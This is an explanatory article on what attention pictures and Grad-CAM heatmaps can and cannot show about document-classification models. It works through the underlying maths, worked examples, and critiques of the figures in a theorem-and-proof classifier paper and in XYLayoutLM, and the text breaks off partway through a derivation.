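# What attention pictures and Grad-CAM heatmaps can and cannot show about document models

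## Document models and how the two kinds of picture are made

A document model is a neural network that takes a page, or part of one, and classifies it, labels its words or answers questions about it. For example, it might separate scanned letters from invoices or find the total on a receipt. People who publish document models often include a picture as evidence of what the model relies on, and two kinds are common. An attention picture shows the weights the network gives to other pieces of the input when it processes one piece, usually as lines between words. A Grad-CAM heatmap colours the page image, using red where the method finds the most support for the model's answer.

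Suppose a model labels a paragraph in a mathematics article as a proof, and the picture shows the paragraph's first word, "Proof", in red. Researchers might conclude that the model relies on that word. This conclusion is justified only if the number represented by the red tracks the word's effect on the label. The label must also depend on the word itself, not on something that usually comes with it, such as the small square that closes a proof. If the researchers mean the model in general, both conditions must also hold on other pages, including pages set in another style.

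The example is close to a real one. In *Modular Multimodal Machine Learning for Extraction of Theorems and Proofs*, Mishra, Gauquier and Senellart (2023) trained networks to sort the paragraphs of mathematics papers into theorems, proofs and ordinary text, and illustrated the networks with both attention pictures and Grad-CAM heatmaps.

### What goes into a document model

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of explanation methods for document models, lists four kinds of input, or modalities: the text, the reading order, the layout (where each word is on the page) and the image. Many models combine all four, while others leave some out. The choice of inputs limits what a picture of the model can show.

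The simplest design is a transformer that takes only text. Software extracts the words from the file or scan and splits them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and updates the vectors layer by layer. To classify a whole text, it usually passes the final vector of one extra token, the class token or [CLS], to a classifier. The text model of Mishra and colleagues has 12 layers and 12 attention heads, like the widely used language model RoBERTa, but they pretrained it from scratch on mathematics articles. This network receives the word "Proof" without any information about whether the journal printed it in bold or italics.

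Other transformers combine the text with layout, and often with the page image. *LayoutLMv3* (Huang, Lv and colleagues, 2022) uses a single sequence containing up to 512 text tokens, each with the coordinates of a box around its text segment, followed by 196 image tokens. To make the image tokens, it shrinks the page to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into squares 16 pixels wide. Letters on an ordinary printed page are then one or two pixels high, so the image tokens can show the page's appearance but hardly its wording. *LiLT* (Wang, Jin and Ding, 2022) leaves out the image and processes text and layout in two parallel streams that exchange information in every layer. The layout stream is meant to learn from documents in one language and then work with a text model for another.

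A third design takes only pixels as input. A convolutional neural network, or CNN, slides small learned filters over the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs, and later layers apply new filters to the maps of earlier ones. The maps keep the arrangement of the picture, so a high number at the top left of a map comes from near the top left of the page. Mishra and colleagues used a CNN called EfficientNetV2M on pictures of single paragraphs. They cropped or padded each picture to 400 by 1400 pixels, because stretching would have distorted the letters and symbols. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token.

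Generative vision-language models, which take a page image and write text, now do much of this work. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes single systems that transcribe pages, recover their structure and answer questions about them. According to Saifullah and colleagues, classifying and labelling models are still used because they are cheap to run, easy to adapt and small enough to run in-house, so private documents can stay there.

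A model that gets both the words and the look of a page could use either to identify the page's type, and its accuracy would not reveal which. On RVL-CDIP, a standard collection of scanned pages to sort by type, Huang and colleagues list 89.8% accuracy for BERT, a language model that gets only the words, and 95.4% for the base version of LayoutLMv3. Mishra and colleagues quote 92.1% on document classification for DiT, a vision transformer that gets only the pixels. The words and the look of a page evidently carry much of the same information about its type. The gaps are larger on FUNSD, a set of noisy scanned forms whose words the model has to label. RoBERTa scores 66.5 out of 100 with text alone, BROS scores 83.1 with text and layout, and LayoutLMv3 scores 90.3 with text, layout and image. These are different models with different training, so the gaps do not cleanly measure what each input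 contributes, but layout very probably helps a good deal.

### From self-attention to lines between words

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, which relies on an operation called self-attention to pass information between tokens. Earlier networks had used self-attention too, but mostly alongside other ways of reading a sequence. Within one layer of a transformer, three learned matrices multiply the vector of each token $i$ and give three new vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query of one token meets the key of every token, its own included, in a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Each dot product is then divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key; without this step the dot products can grow so large that training stalls. A function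 called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The number $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight of token $i$ on token $j$. The output $z_i$ is the sum of all the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight. Queries and keys therefore determine how much of each token's value goes into $z_i$.

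One such unit is an attention head. A layer runs several heads side by side, each with its own matrices, then joins their outputs and multiplies them by one more matrix. The network adds the result to the vector that the token had before the layer. This shortcut around the attention step is called the residual path, and it preserves the token's earlier content whatever the attention weights are. After a normalisation, a small feed-forward network, which also has a residual path around it, processes each token's vector separately. By the second layer, the vector at the position of "Proof" contains information from other words.

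Document models change the recipe at the score. Abdallah, Eberharter and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers and Language Models in Form Understanding*, give the version from LayoutLMv2, the predecessor of LayoutLMv3. If $s_{ij}$ is the ordinary score before softmax, the new score is

$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + b^{(1D)}_{j-i} + b^{(2D_x)}_{x_j - x_i} + b^{(2D_y)}_{y_j - y_i}$$

where each $b$ is a learned number that depends only on how far apart the two tokens are: in reading order, across the page and down the page. LayoutLMv3 keeps such terms. In LiLT the score in the text stream is the sum of a text score and a layout score. When Wang and colleagues tested this sharing on forms in eight languages, the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.80 with it and 0.68 when the two streams met only at the output. So a heavy weight between "Total" and "42.00" on a receipt may come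 from what the two strings mean, or from the fact that they stand on the same line. The picture looks the same in both cases.

As a small example of what goes into the drawing, suppose a text has three tokens, [CLS], "Proof" and "Let", and one head uses vectors of four numbers, so that $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$. The query for [CLS] is (1, 1, 1, 1). The keys are (1, −1, 0, 0) for [CLS], (2, 1, 1, 0) for "Proof" and (1, 0, 1, 0) for "Let".

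| Token | Dot product with the query | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| "Proof" | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| "Let" | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented BertViz, the display tool that Mishra and colleagues cite for their attention picture. Its attention-head view lists the tokens in two columns and joins them with lines, which are stronger for heavier weights. For the example, it would draw a strong line from [CLS] on the left to "Proof" on the right, a fainter one to "Let" and a barely visible one to [CLS] itself. Each head has its own colour. A second view shows all layers and heads as thumbnails, and a third shows the queries and keys of a single head. None of the views shows the value vectors, which Vig left for future work.

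Someone also has to choose which weights to draw. Vig points out that BERT-Large has 24 layers of 16 heads, which makes 384 patterns for every input. The base version of LayoutLMv3 has 144 heads, and on a full page each head has about half a million weights, one for every pair of tokens. Vig's examples include heads in which every word's weight goes to the word before it, and others in which the weight is spread almost evenly. A published attention picture normally shows one layer, and sometimes one head, so an author who wants a strong line to "Proof" can search many heads for one.

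Vaswani and colleagues hoped that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" as a side benefit, and they noted heads whose patterns followed the grammar of the sentence. Vig was more reserved, conceding that attention may have limited value in explaining individual predictions. Vig's tool was meant for exploring a model, for example by finding heads that link pronouns to occupations by gender.

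### How Grad-CAM colours a page

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for CNNs, to produce a heatmap by working backwards from the model's answer. The method needs one output score $y^c$, such as the score for the class "proof" before the final softmax, and the feature maps $A^k$ of one convolutional layer. This is usually the last convolutional layer, whose maps respond to whole parts of objects and still keep their rough positions.

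For every cell $(i, j)$ of every map, the method computes the gradient of the score: how fast $y^c$ would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. It averages the gradients over all $Z$ cells of a map, which gives a single weight per map. Then it adds up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative results to zero, an operation with the name ReLU:

$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big)$$

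Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to keep only the cells that count in favour of the class. They reasoned that negative cells probably belong to some other class.

Suppose a CNN has two feature maps of four cells each, laid over a paragraph with "Proof" at the top left and the closing square at the bottom right. The gradients for map 1 are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, which average 0.5. Those for map 2 are −0.2, −0.2, −0.4 and 0, which average −0.2.

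| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.2 × map 2 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last steps are to enlarge this grid to the size of the picture, with smooth transitions between cells, and to rescale the numbers for display. The reader of the paper would then see a red patch over "Proof" and a paler one over the closing square. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this enlarging and rescaling as the usual practice. It also notes that transformers have no feature maps of this kind, so there is no single version of Grad-CAM for them.

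In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional maps measure 14 by 14 cells. When such a map is enlarged to fit a full A4 page, each cell covers 15 by 21 millimetres, or about four lines of print, so a red spot on "Proof" also covers the words beside and below it. Pictures of single paragraphs, like those of Mishra and colleagues, give a finer grid. Rescaling the colours usually makes the strongest cell red, however weak the support for the class was.

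Grad-CAM became popular because it works on an existing CNN without retraining and needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. It is also flexible, since $y^c$ can be any output with a gradient, such as a word in an answer. Occlusion, an older method, covers one patch of the image at a time and runs the network again for each patch. Selvaraju and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly ten times as much computation. On their example photograph of a dog and a cat, the two methods gave very similar maps.

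### Faithful and plausible explanations

A heatmap can lack faithfulness or plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing the two. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People using this system would make better decisions because they would distrust answers with odd-looking highlights, yet the highlights would be unrelated to the model's reasoning. People's approval of an explanation, or even their success in using it, therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. Experts cannot settle the matter by inspection either, because anyone who already understood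 the model would not need the explanation.

The heatmap that colors the word "Proof" red is very plausible because a mathematician would point to the same word, so it is easy to accept without a test. The authors would look for a bug if a heatmap highlighted the left margin, but they would publish one that matched their expectations.

Grad-CAM is a post-hoc explanation, computed from a finished model by a separate procedure, whereas attention weights are part of the model's own computation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that attention weights still need testing, because the idea that a mechanism explains itself is a claim like any other. They also treat every heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others. Heatmaps tend to rest on the further assumption that each part contributes independently of the rest, which is doubtful for "Proof" and the closing square, since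 either may be enough when the other is missing.

They are equally critical of the opposite habit of declaring a method unfaithful because of one counterexample. Every explanation simplifies, so a patient critic will find a counterexample to any of them. They think it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. That seems right, and it means that a poor result for attention on one model does not rule it out for another.

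### Four claims of rising strength

"The model relies on the word" can mean several things, and evidence that supports one meaning may be much too weak to support another.

1. *Access.* The information is available to the model. A CNN has access to the typeface of "Proof"; a text-only transformer does not.
2. *Response on this page.* If someone changes the word and leaves everything else alone, the output score moves.
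3. *Need on this page.* Without the word, the model would give the paragraph a different label.
4. *General reliance.* Across the range of pages that the model will meet, its labels depend on the word.

Suppose that deleting the word "Proof" lowers the model's probability for the label "proof" from 0.97 to 0.90. The word affects the probability, but the label stays the same without it because something else in the paragraph, perhaps a phrase like "we conclude by", is enough. If the word and the closing square are each enough to keep the probability unchanged, deleting only one of them has no effect, and a hasty tester would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

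A feature can also be sufficient without being necessary. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), a study of the explanations that language models give, scored the features cited in each explanation separately for necessity and sufficiency. The two rankings agreed only in part. In a task about recommending an advisor, their average correlation was between 0.18 and 0.35, depending on the model, and in a task about monitoring prompts it was between 0.38 and 0.87. A picture with a single colour scale cannot show necessity and sufficiency separately.

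*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses a related ladder, borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association (two things occur together), intervention (changing one changes the other) and counterfactual (what would have happened in this very case). The paper argues that researchers often have evidence of association but report it in the language of the higher rungs. "The model relies on the word", written under an attention picture, is an example. A weight of 0.67 shows that one head gave "Proof" a large share on this input. This describes a route inside the network, but nobody has yet changed anything to test its effect. The gradient in Grad-CAM comes closer to a claim about response, since it measures how a very small change in a feature map would affect the score. It doesn't measure the effect of deleting a word, which is a much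 larger and different kind of change.

Access and response are not enough for a safety audit. An auditor has to predict what the model will do on untested pages, including pages altered by a forger, and that depends on what the model needs and relies on in general. Imagine a model that flags fraudulent insurance claims by a stamp that one branch office puts on its forms. A heatmap that highlighted the claimed amount would look sensible and could get the model approved, but the model would fail as soon as the office changed its stamp. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and call this possibly the worst outcome. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns more generally that unfaithful explanations can hide the ways a model fails and give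 its users unwarranted confidence.

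## Two published cases: what the pictures were said to show

### A classifier for theorems and proofs

Mishra and colleagues want to build a searchable collection of mathematical results, so that a mathematician who learns that a theorem is false could find every result that depends on it. Software must first find the theorems and proofs in PDF files, so their system labels each paragraph as theorem, proof or basic text. The theorem label also covers lemmas, definitions and formal remarks. A fourth label, "overlap", is a reject class for paragraphs that the software extracted badly, for example by joining the end of a theorem to the basic text that follows.

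The correct labels come from the papers' source files, written in LaTeX, the typesetting language of most mathematics papers. These files mark where each theorem and proof begins and ends. The researchers randomly picked 3,682 papers for validation from a collection of about 197,000. These contain about 529,000 paragraphs, of which 59% are basic text, 24% belong to proofs and 16% to theorems.

Three models each classify a paragraph from one kind of information. The text transformer gets the words. The image model, EfficientNetV2M, gets a picture of the paragraph with the colours inverted, so the letters are white on black. The font model, a small recurrent network that processes a sequence item by item, gets only the typeface and size of each word. A combined model merges the internal features of all three. A final transformer then processes the features of neighbouring paragraphs together,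 in windows of 16, because a paragraph between two proof paragraphs is probably part of a proof too.

### What the appendix claims

The pictures are in the appendix. For the text model, Mishra and colleagues drew the attention weights of the last layer. They report that in "informal experiments" words such as "Theorem" and "Proof", as well as numberings, had a strong weight in determining the label, which they call unsurprising. For the image model, they show Grad-CAM heatmaps of sample paragraphs, one opening with "Proof." and another with "Theorem 4." They first say these heatmaps show that the model attends to the keywords and to italics, but later conclude, more cautiously, that it captures "some layout-based information".

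The statement about the text model claims more than the drawing shows, because the appendix reports no test of whether removing the word would change the label. The word "layout" is also misleading, because the image model gets a crop of one paragraph and cannot use the paragraph's position on the page. At most, the heatmaps relate to the paragraph's own appearance, such as its typeface or indentation.

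The appendix also introduces the attention figure as an example of Grad-CAM, although another passage cites Vig's display tool for it. This is probably a slip, but it could lead readers to think that the lines measure support for a label. A Grad-CAM heatmap for "proof" can differ from one for "theorem", whereas the lines of an attention picture are the same whichever label the reader asks about.

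The paper refers readers to Mishra's doctoral thesis, *Multimodal Extraction of Proofs and Theorems from the Scientific Literature* (2024), for explainability, so the appendix may not be the fullest account.

### The accuracy tables

The paper's main results are its accuracy tables, which do not depend on the pictures and are a useful check on them. The main measure is mean F1, the average of the F1 scores for theorem, proof and basic text, so a model cannot score well by always answering "basic". The last two columns below give the share of theorem and proof paragraphs that each model finds when it judges paragraphs one at a time.

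| Model | Mean F1, single paragraphs | Mean F1, with neighbours | Theorems found | Proofs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "basic" | 24.85 | – | 0% | 0% |
| First-word lookup | 44.20 | – | – | – |
| Font | 45.48 | 71.77 | 38% | 4% |
| Image | 60.33 | 77.66 | 62% | 22% |
| Text | 72.33 | 86.67 | 60% | 67% |
| Combined | 75.37 | 87.18 | 68% | 62% |

The first-word lookup is a baseline that uses no neural network. It has a list of typical first words for each label and ignores the rest of the paragraph. The text model scores 28 points higher, so it evidently uses more than the lookup does.

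But the lookup is a crude stand-in for keyword use, so that gap does not measure how little keywords matter. The lookup's accuracy is 52.84%, below the 59.41% from always answering "basic". It must therefore get more basic paragraphs wrong than theorem and proof paragraphs right. A rule that reacted only to "Proof." at the start of a paragraph would presumably mislabel far fewer basic paragraphs. The text model can also combine a keyword with the words and numbers around it.

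A better reason to doubt that the model relies only on keywords is that many proof paragraphs don't contain one. A proof of several paragraphs normally has the heading "Proof" only in the first. Mishra and colleagues make this point about earlier work by Ginev and Miller, who tested only the first paragraph of each theorem or proof, where the first word usually reveals the label. The text model finds 67% of all proof paragraphs, and it's hard to believe that all of these are first paragraphs. It has to use something else to find the others, and an attention picture of a paragraph that opens with "Proof." cannot show what that is.

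The classifier could well be relying on phrasing. Mishra and colleagues pretrained a second language model on mathematics articles and had it fill in the blank in "This concludes the ...". Its predictions included "proof", "lemma" and "claim", while the general-purpose BERT predicted "game" and "episode". The model pretrained on mathematics had learned how proofs usually end, and a classifier built on similar pretraining could use the same patterns.

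The image model finds only 22% of proof paragraphs, or about 28,000 out of 125,500. This doesn't refute the heatmaps, because a model that recognised proofs by their heading might score this low by missing the paragraphs without one. But the image model was also trained on less than half as many papers as the text model (about 9,000 against 20,000), so it may have learned less. Two heatmaps of paragraphs with headings aren't enough to show which explanation is right, and they give no information about the roughly 97,600 proof paragraphs that the model missed.

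The image model does slightly better than the text model on theorems. The font model, which receives no words, finds 38% of theorems but only 4% of proofs. Some journal styles print whole theorems in italics, while the body of a proof usually looks like ordinary text. That would explain the difference, and it makes the appendix's claim about italics more credible than the heatmaps alone do. But the font model's result shows only that this model can find some theorems from typeface. The image model has access to the same italics but may use other features.

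Adding fonts and images to the text model gained only three points. The biggest improvement comes from adding the neighbouring paragraphs, which raises the combined model's score from 75.37 to 87.18. Part of this gain may come from the page numbers and positions that the last transformer also receives, or from its extra training. Neither picture covers this step, since each shows one component model working on one paragraph. In the full system, the word "Proof" may affect paragraphs that do not contain it, because the last transformer passes information between neighbours. A paragraph that does contain the word might also keep its label if the word were removed. *TheoremView* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a public demonstration that also combines the three kinds of input with a model of the paragraph sequence, so the pictures do not explain the system that produces its labels.

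### What a red "Proof." leaves open

Suppose the heatmap is correct and the image model does respond to the patch where "Proof." appears. At least four things in that patch could cause the response.

The model could be responding to the word itself, meaning the shapes of its letters. It should then still work on a journal that prints the word in plain type, but not on a French paper that has "Démonstration" instead. It could be responding to the bold type, in which case it might also react to "Notation." or any other bold opening. It could be responding to the word's position, since the first word in a crop of one paragraph is always at the top left of the text, and a model may have learned to take most of its evidence from there. Or it could be responding to the white space around the word, such as an indent or a wider gap after the heading, or to some combination of these cues.

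These readings predict different failures, but the red patch in the sample paragraph covers all four features. The text model has fewer possible readings, but the word and its position at the start still occur together.

The sample paragraph is a proof, but it cites "Theorem 3" and "Theorem 16" mid-sentence. A model that reacted to keywords anywhere in the text would find evidence for both the theorem and proof labels, so the model probably uses typeface or position to tell a heading from a cross-reference. This is a guess about what a sensible model would do, and the heatmap does not test it.

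An anecdote in the appendix comes closer to a test. The font model correctly labelled the blocks of a Russian article, whose keywords the English-trained text model could not use. On that article, at least, typeface was enough for the font model without any English keywords. Mishra and colleagues do not report the image model's result on the same pages, which would have been more useful for judging the heatmaps. Separating the four readings properly would require editing the paragraph one feature at a time.

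### The problem of selected examples

A few pictures can illustrate a claim about a model, but they are poor evidence for it unless the reader knows how the authors chose them. Suppose the heatmap peaks on the keyword in only one paragraph out of ten. An author who looks through thirty heatmaps can expect to find about three that would make a good figure, and has a 96% chance of finding at least one. A reader who sees only the figure can't distinguish this model from one whose heatmaps peak on the keyword every time.

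Nothing suggests that Mishra and colleagues searched in this way. They call their attention experiments informal and say that they picked the sentences for the fill-in-the-blank comparison on purpose. But selection doesn't require bad faith. An author illustrating a proof classifier will naturally pick a paragraph that looks like a proof, which means one that starts with "Proof." The sample input on the code page of Mishra, Gauquier and Senellart also starts with that word. Examples chosen this way always contain the keyword, so they cannot show what the model does with paragraphs that lack it.

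With attention pictures, the choice of layer and head can favour the expected answer even when the paragraph is a random one.

A better procedure would be to draw paragraphs at random before looking at any heatmap, include wrong labels and paragraphs from the middle of proofs, and report how often the highest value falls on a keyword. Other researchers could do this in this case, because the code page has the trained models and identifies the validation papers. The result would replace an impression from a few examples with a rate, although even a high rate would leave the four readings of the red patch open.

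### Bolder lines in XYLayoutLM

Gu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *XYLayoutLM*, used an attention picture to argue that one model is better than another. They made two changes to LayoutXLM, a multilingual version of LayoutLMv2. First, because text-recognition software often delivers the words of a form in a jumbled order, XYLayoutLM sorts them by repeatedly cutting the page along its empty horizontal and vertical strips. During training, it also randomly shifts some word boxes by a few pixels, so that the model is trained on several plausible reading orders. Second, it uses a new position encoding, in which small filters compute a position signal for each token from its neighbours.

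To make the picture, Gu and colleagues gave both models the same document in the same reading order. They drew the scores between all 561 tokens (512 for text and 49 for the image) in the twelfth head of the first and last layers, "without normalization". XYLayoutLM's scores were larger in most layers, which they took to mean that it better captures the relations among tokens. They also noticed bolder bright lines, which they attributed to the new position encoding. They believed this encoding extracts more layout information from nearby tokens.

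"Without normalization" presumably means before softmax, when the size of a score means little by itself. In the earlier example with [CLS], "Proof" and "Let", the three scores were 0, 2 and 1. Adding 5 to each gives 5, 7 and 6, which would look much brighter in a picture, but softmax returns the same weights, 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, because only the differences between the scores matter. Doubling the scores to 0, 4 and 2 does change the weights, to 0.02, 0.87 and 0.12. The head then concentrates more on one token, but it may be the wrong one. After softmax, each token's weights add up to 1 in both models, so neither model can have larger weights overall.

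The sample is also very small, with one document and two of the model's 144 heads. Comparing the same head number in both models has some basis, since XYLayoutLM started from LayoutXLM's trained weights and its twelfth head may have kept much of its role. But further training changes any model's scores. A second training run of LayoutXLM with a different random start would have shown how much they vary between runs of the same model.

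More surprisingly, the comparison includes no check against real relations, although the researchers' forms come with annotated links. They could have counted how often a head's largest weight joins a linked pair. The picture also cannot show which of the two changes made the lines bolder, because XYLayoutLM contains both. On relations in Chinese forms, the new position encoding alone raised the F1 score only from 0.707 to 0.710. The reading order with random shifts raised it to 0.739, and both together raised it to 0.745.

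Gu and colleagues may well be right that XYLayoutLM captures relations better than LayoutXLM. Across forms in seven languages, its average F1 score for finding relations was 0.678, against 0.643 for LayoutXLM. They present this direct evidence as a main result and the attention picture as an extra.

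## Mathematical analysis: what an attention weight leaves out

Suppose an attention picture avoids the faults of the XYLayoutLM example by showing weights after softmax, for a page, layer and head chosen at random. The line from [CLS] to "Proof" still represents one number in a long calculation, and the word's effect on the label also depends on the rest of that calculation.

### What the weight multiplies

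An attention weight multiplies a value vector, which the picture leaves out. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite the output of a head to make this visible. If $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$ as it enters the layer, the head adds to token $i$ the sum

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where $W^V$ and $b^V$ produce the value and $W^O$ is this head's part of the matrix that follows the heads. Token $j$ therefore contributes $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$. Kobayashi and colleagues propose measuring the length, or norm, of that whole product. They call this norm-based analysis.

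Suppose a head gives "Proof" a weight of 0.9 and "Let" a weight of 0.1, but the transformed vector of "Proof" has a length of 0.1 and that of "Let" has a length of 5. Multiplying each weight by its vector's length gives a contribution of 0.09 for "Proof" and 0.5 for "Let". The picture would show a bold line to "Proof" and a faint one to "Let", although "Let" contributes more than five times as much.

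Gaps this wide are probably rare among ordinary words. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and found that, in an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of their mean. But in the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

Some of the exceptions are also systematic. BERT's input has a [SEP] marker at the end of each paragraph. Clark and colleagues had earlier found that many heads put very large weights on [SEP], yet changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions of hidden words. This is because the heaviest weights on [SEP] tended to fall on the shortest vectors, and so transferred little. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP], but only −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

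Common words had shorter vectors too. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, while rarity and attention weight were almost unrelated (0.06). "Proof" must be one of the more common words in mathematics papers, so a model pretrained on them, like the text model of Mishra and colleagues, may have learned a short vector for it. Training the model to find proofs could just as well have made the vector longer. An attention picture would look the same in both cases.

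The length of a contribution is a better measure than the attention weight alone. In a German-to-English translation system, Kobayashi and colleagues got more accurate word alignments from lengths than from weights. But length ignores direction. Two long contributions that point in opposite directions can cancel out, and a contribution affects the label only if later layers respond to its direction. A long contribution from "Proof" could therefore count for the label "proof", against it, or not at all.

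### Attention to a position is not attention to a word

The lines in an attention picture join words, but from the second layer on, the weights apply to vectors that already mix several words. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, estimated how strong the mixing is. For the vector $e_j^l$ at position $j$ after layer $l$, they computed its gradient with respect to every input token $x_i$ and expressed the length of each gradient as a share of the total:

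$$c_{ij}^l = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

They applied this to BERT on 408 short texts, averaging 58 tokens. The median share of a position's original word was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. At 30% of the positions in the last two layers, some other word had a larger share than the original word.

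Mishra and colleagues drew the attention weights of the last layer, which in a 12-layer model combine the vectors that leave layer 11. If their model mixes tokens as BERT does, the word "Proof" contributes between 11% and 14% of the vector that a line to "Proof" points to. The rest comes mostly from the words around it, since Brunner and colleagues found that near neighbours contribute most at every depth. Similarly, a line to "Let" may transfer information that moved from "Proof" to "Let" in an earlier layer.

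Brunner and colleagues also report evidence for the usual reading. They trained a linear map from the final vectors back to the input vectors, and it identified the right word, among those in the same text, for 93% of tokens. So the word printed beside a line is not arbitrary, but a vector can contain enough information to identify its word and still consist mostly of other information.

### Attention rollout

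Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to correct for mixing by tracing the weights back to the input. Their method, attention rollout, first averages the heads of each layer $l$ into one matrix $\bar{A}^{(l)}$. The residual path also carries each token's earlier vector forward, so they add the identity matrix $I$, which stands for "each token keeps itself", and halve the sum. They then multiply the matrices of all $L$ layers:

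$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar{A}^{(l)} + I\big), \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ estimates how much of input token $j$ reaches position $i$ after the last layer. Matrix multiplication sums over all the paths between the two, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it.

In a two-layer model with the tokens [CLS], "Proof" and "Let", only the [CLS] row of the second layer's attention matrix matters, because the classifier receives only that token.

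| Layer and receiving token | Attention to [CLS], "Proof", "Let" | After adding $I$ and halving |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, [CLS] | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Layer 1, "Proof" | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 |
| Layer 1, "Let" | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.40, 0.55 |
| Layer 2, [CLS] | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.55, 0.05, 0.40 |

Information from "Proof" can reach the final [CLS] by three paths. The path through [CLS] contributes 0.55 × 0.30 = 0.165, the path through "Proof" itself 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, and the path through "Let" 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16, for a total of 0.37. The same sum is 0.28 for "Let" and 0.35 for [CLS]. A picture of the last layer would show a bold line to "Let" (0.8) and a faint one to "Proof" (0.1), but rollout ranks "Proof" higher because "Let" attended mainly to "Proof" in the first layer.

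Rollout corrects for mixing only by making other assumptions. It assumes that attention and the residual path contribute equally. If the attention output were a tenth as long as the vector on the residual path, a share of about 0.09 for attention would be more accurate than 0.5. Rollout also ignores the value vectors, so in every layer a heavy weight counts in full even when it multiplies a short vector. Because rollout averages the heads, a single decisive head among twelve counts for only one twelfth of the average. The formula also omits the feed-forward networks, which transform every token between attention steps.

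The formula contains no class score either. Leem and Seo (2024) point out in *Attention Guided CAM* that rollout leaves out the classifier at the end of the network and gives the same map for every class. In one of Abnar and Zuidema's examples, the model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb after "the article on NNP large systems" (NNP stands for a proper noun). It correctly chose the singular, yet rollout gave relatively high scores to both "article" and "systems", though "systems" would lead a careless reader to choose the plural. A word can therefore get a high rollout score even when it counts against the model's answer.

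Abnar and Zuidema themselves advise caution because of their simplifying assumptions. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) accepts that rollout does not distinguish between classes but values it as a direct reading of the routes information can take to [CLS]. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) sensibly uses "influence" to mean a property of the rollout matrix, not of the vectors inside the network. Rollout is better suited than a single layer's weights to asking where [CLS] could have got its information, and on Abnar and Zuidema's verb task it agreed better with the effect of blanking out words.

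They also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow from each input token. The computation their algorithm needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout, so Saifullah and colleagues left it out of their benchmark of document models.

### Different weights, same output

Even within one head, some of the detail in an attention picture may have no effect on the head's output. Brunner and colleagues proved that, on long inputs, infinitely many sets of attention weights give a head exactly the same output.

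Take the weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$ that one token gives to $n$ tokens, and let each value vector $v_j$ have $d$ numbers. Now change every weight by some amount $\delta_j$. The output stays the same, and the weights still add up to 1, if

$$\sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

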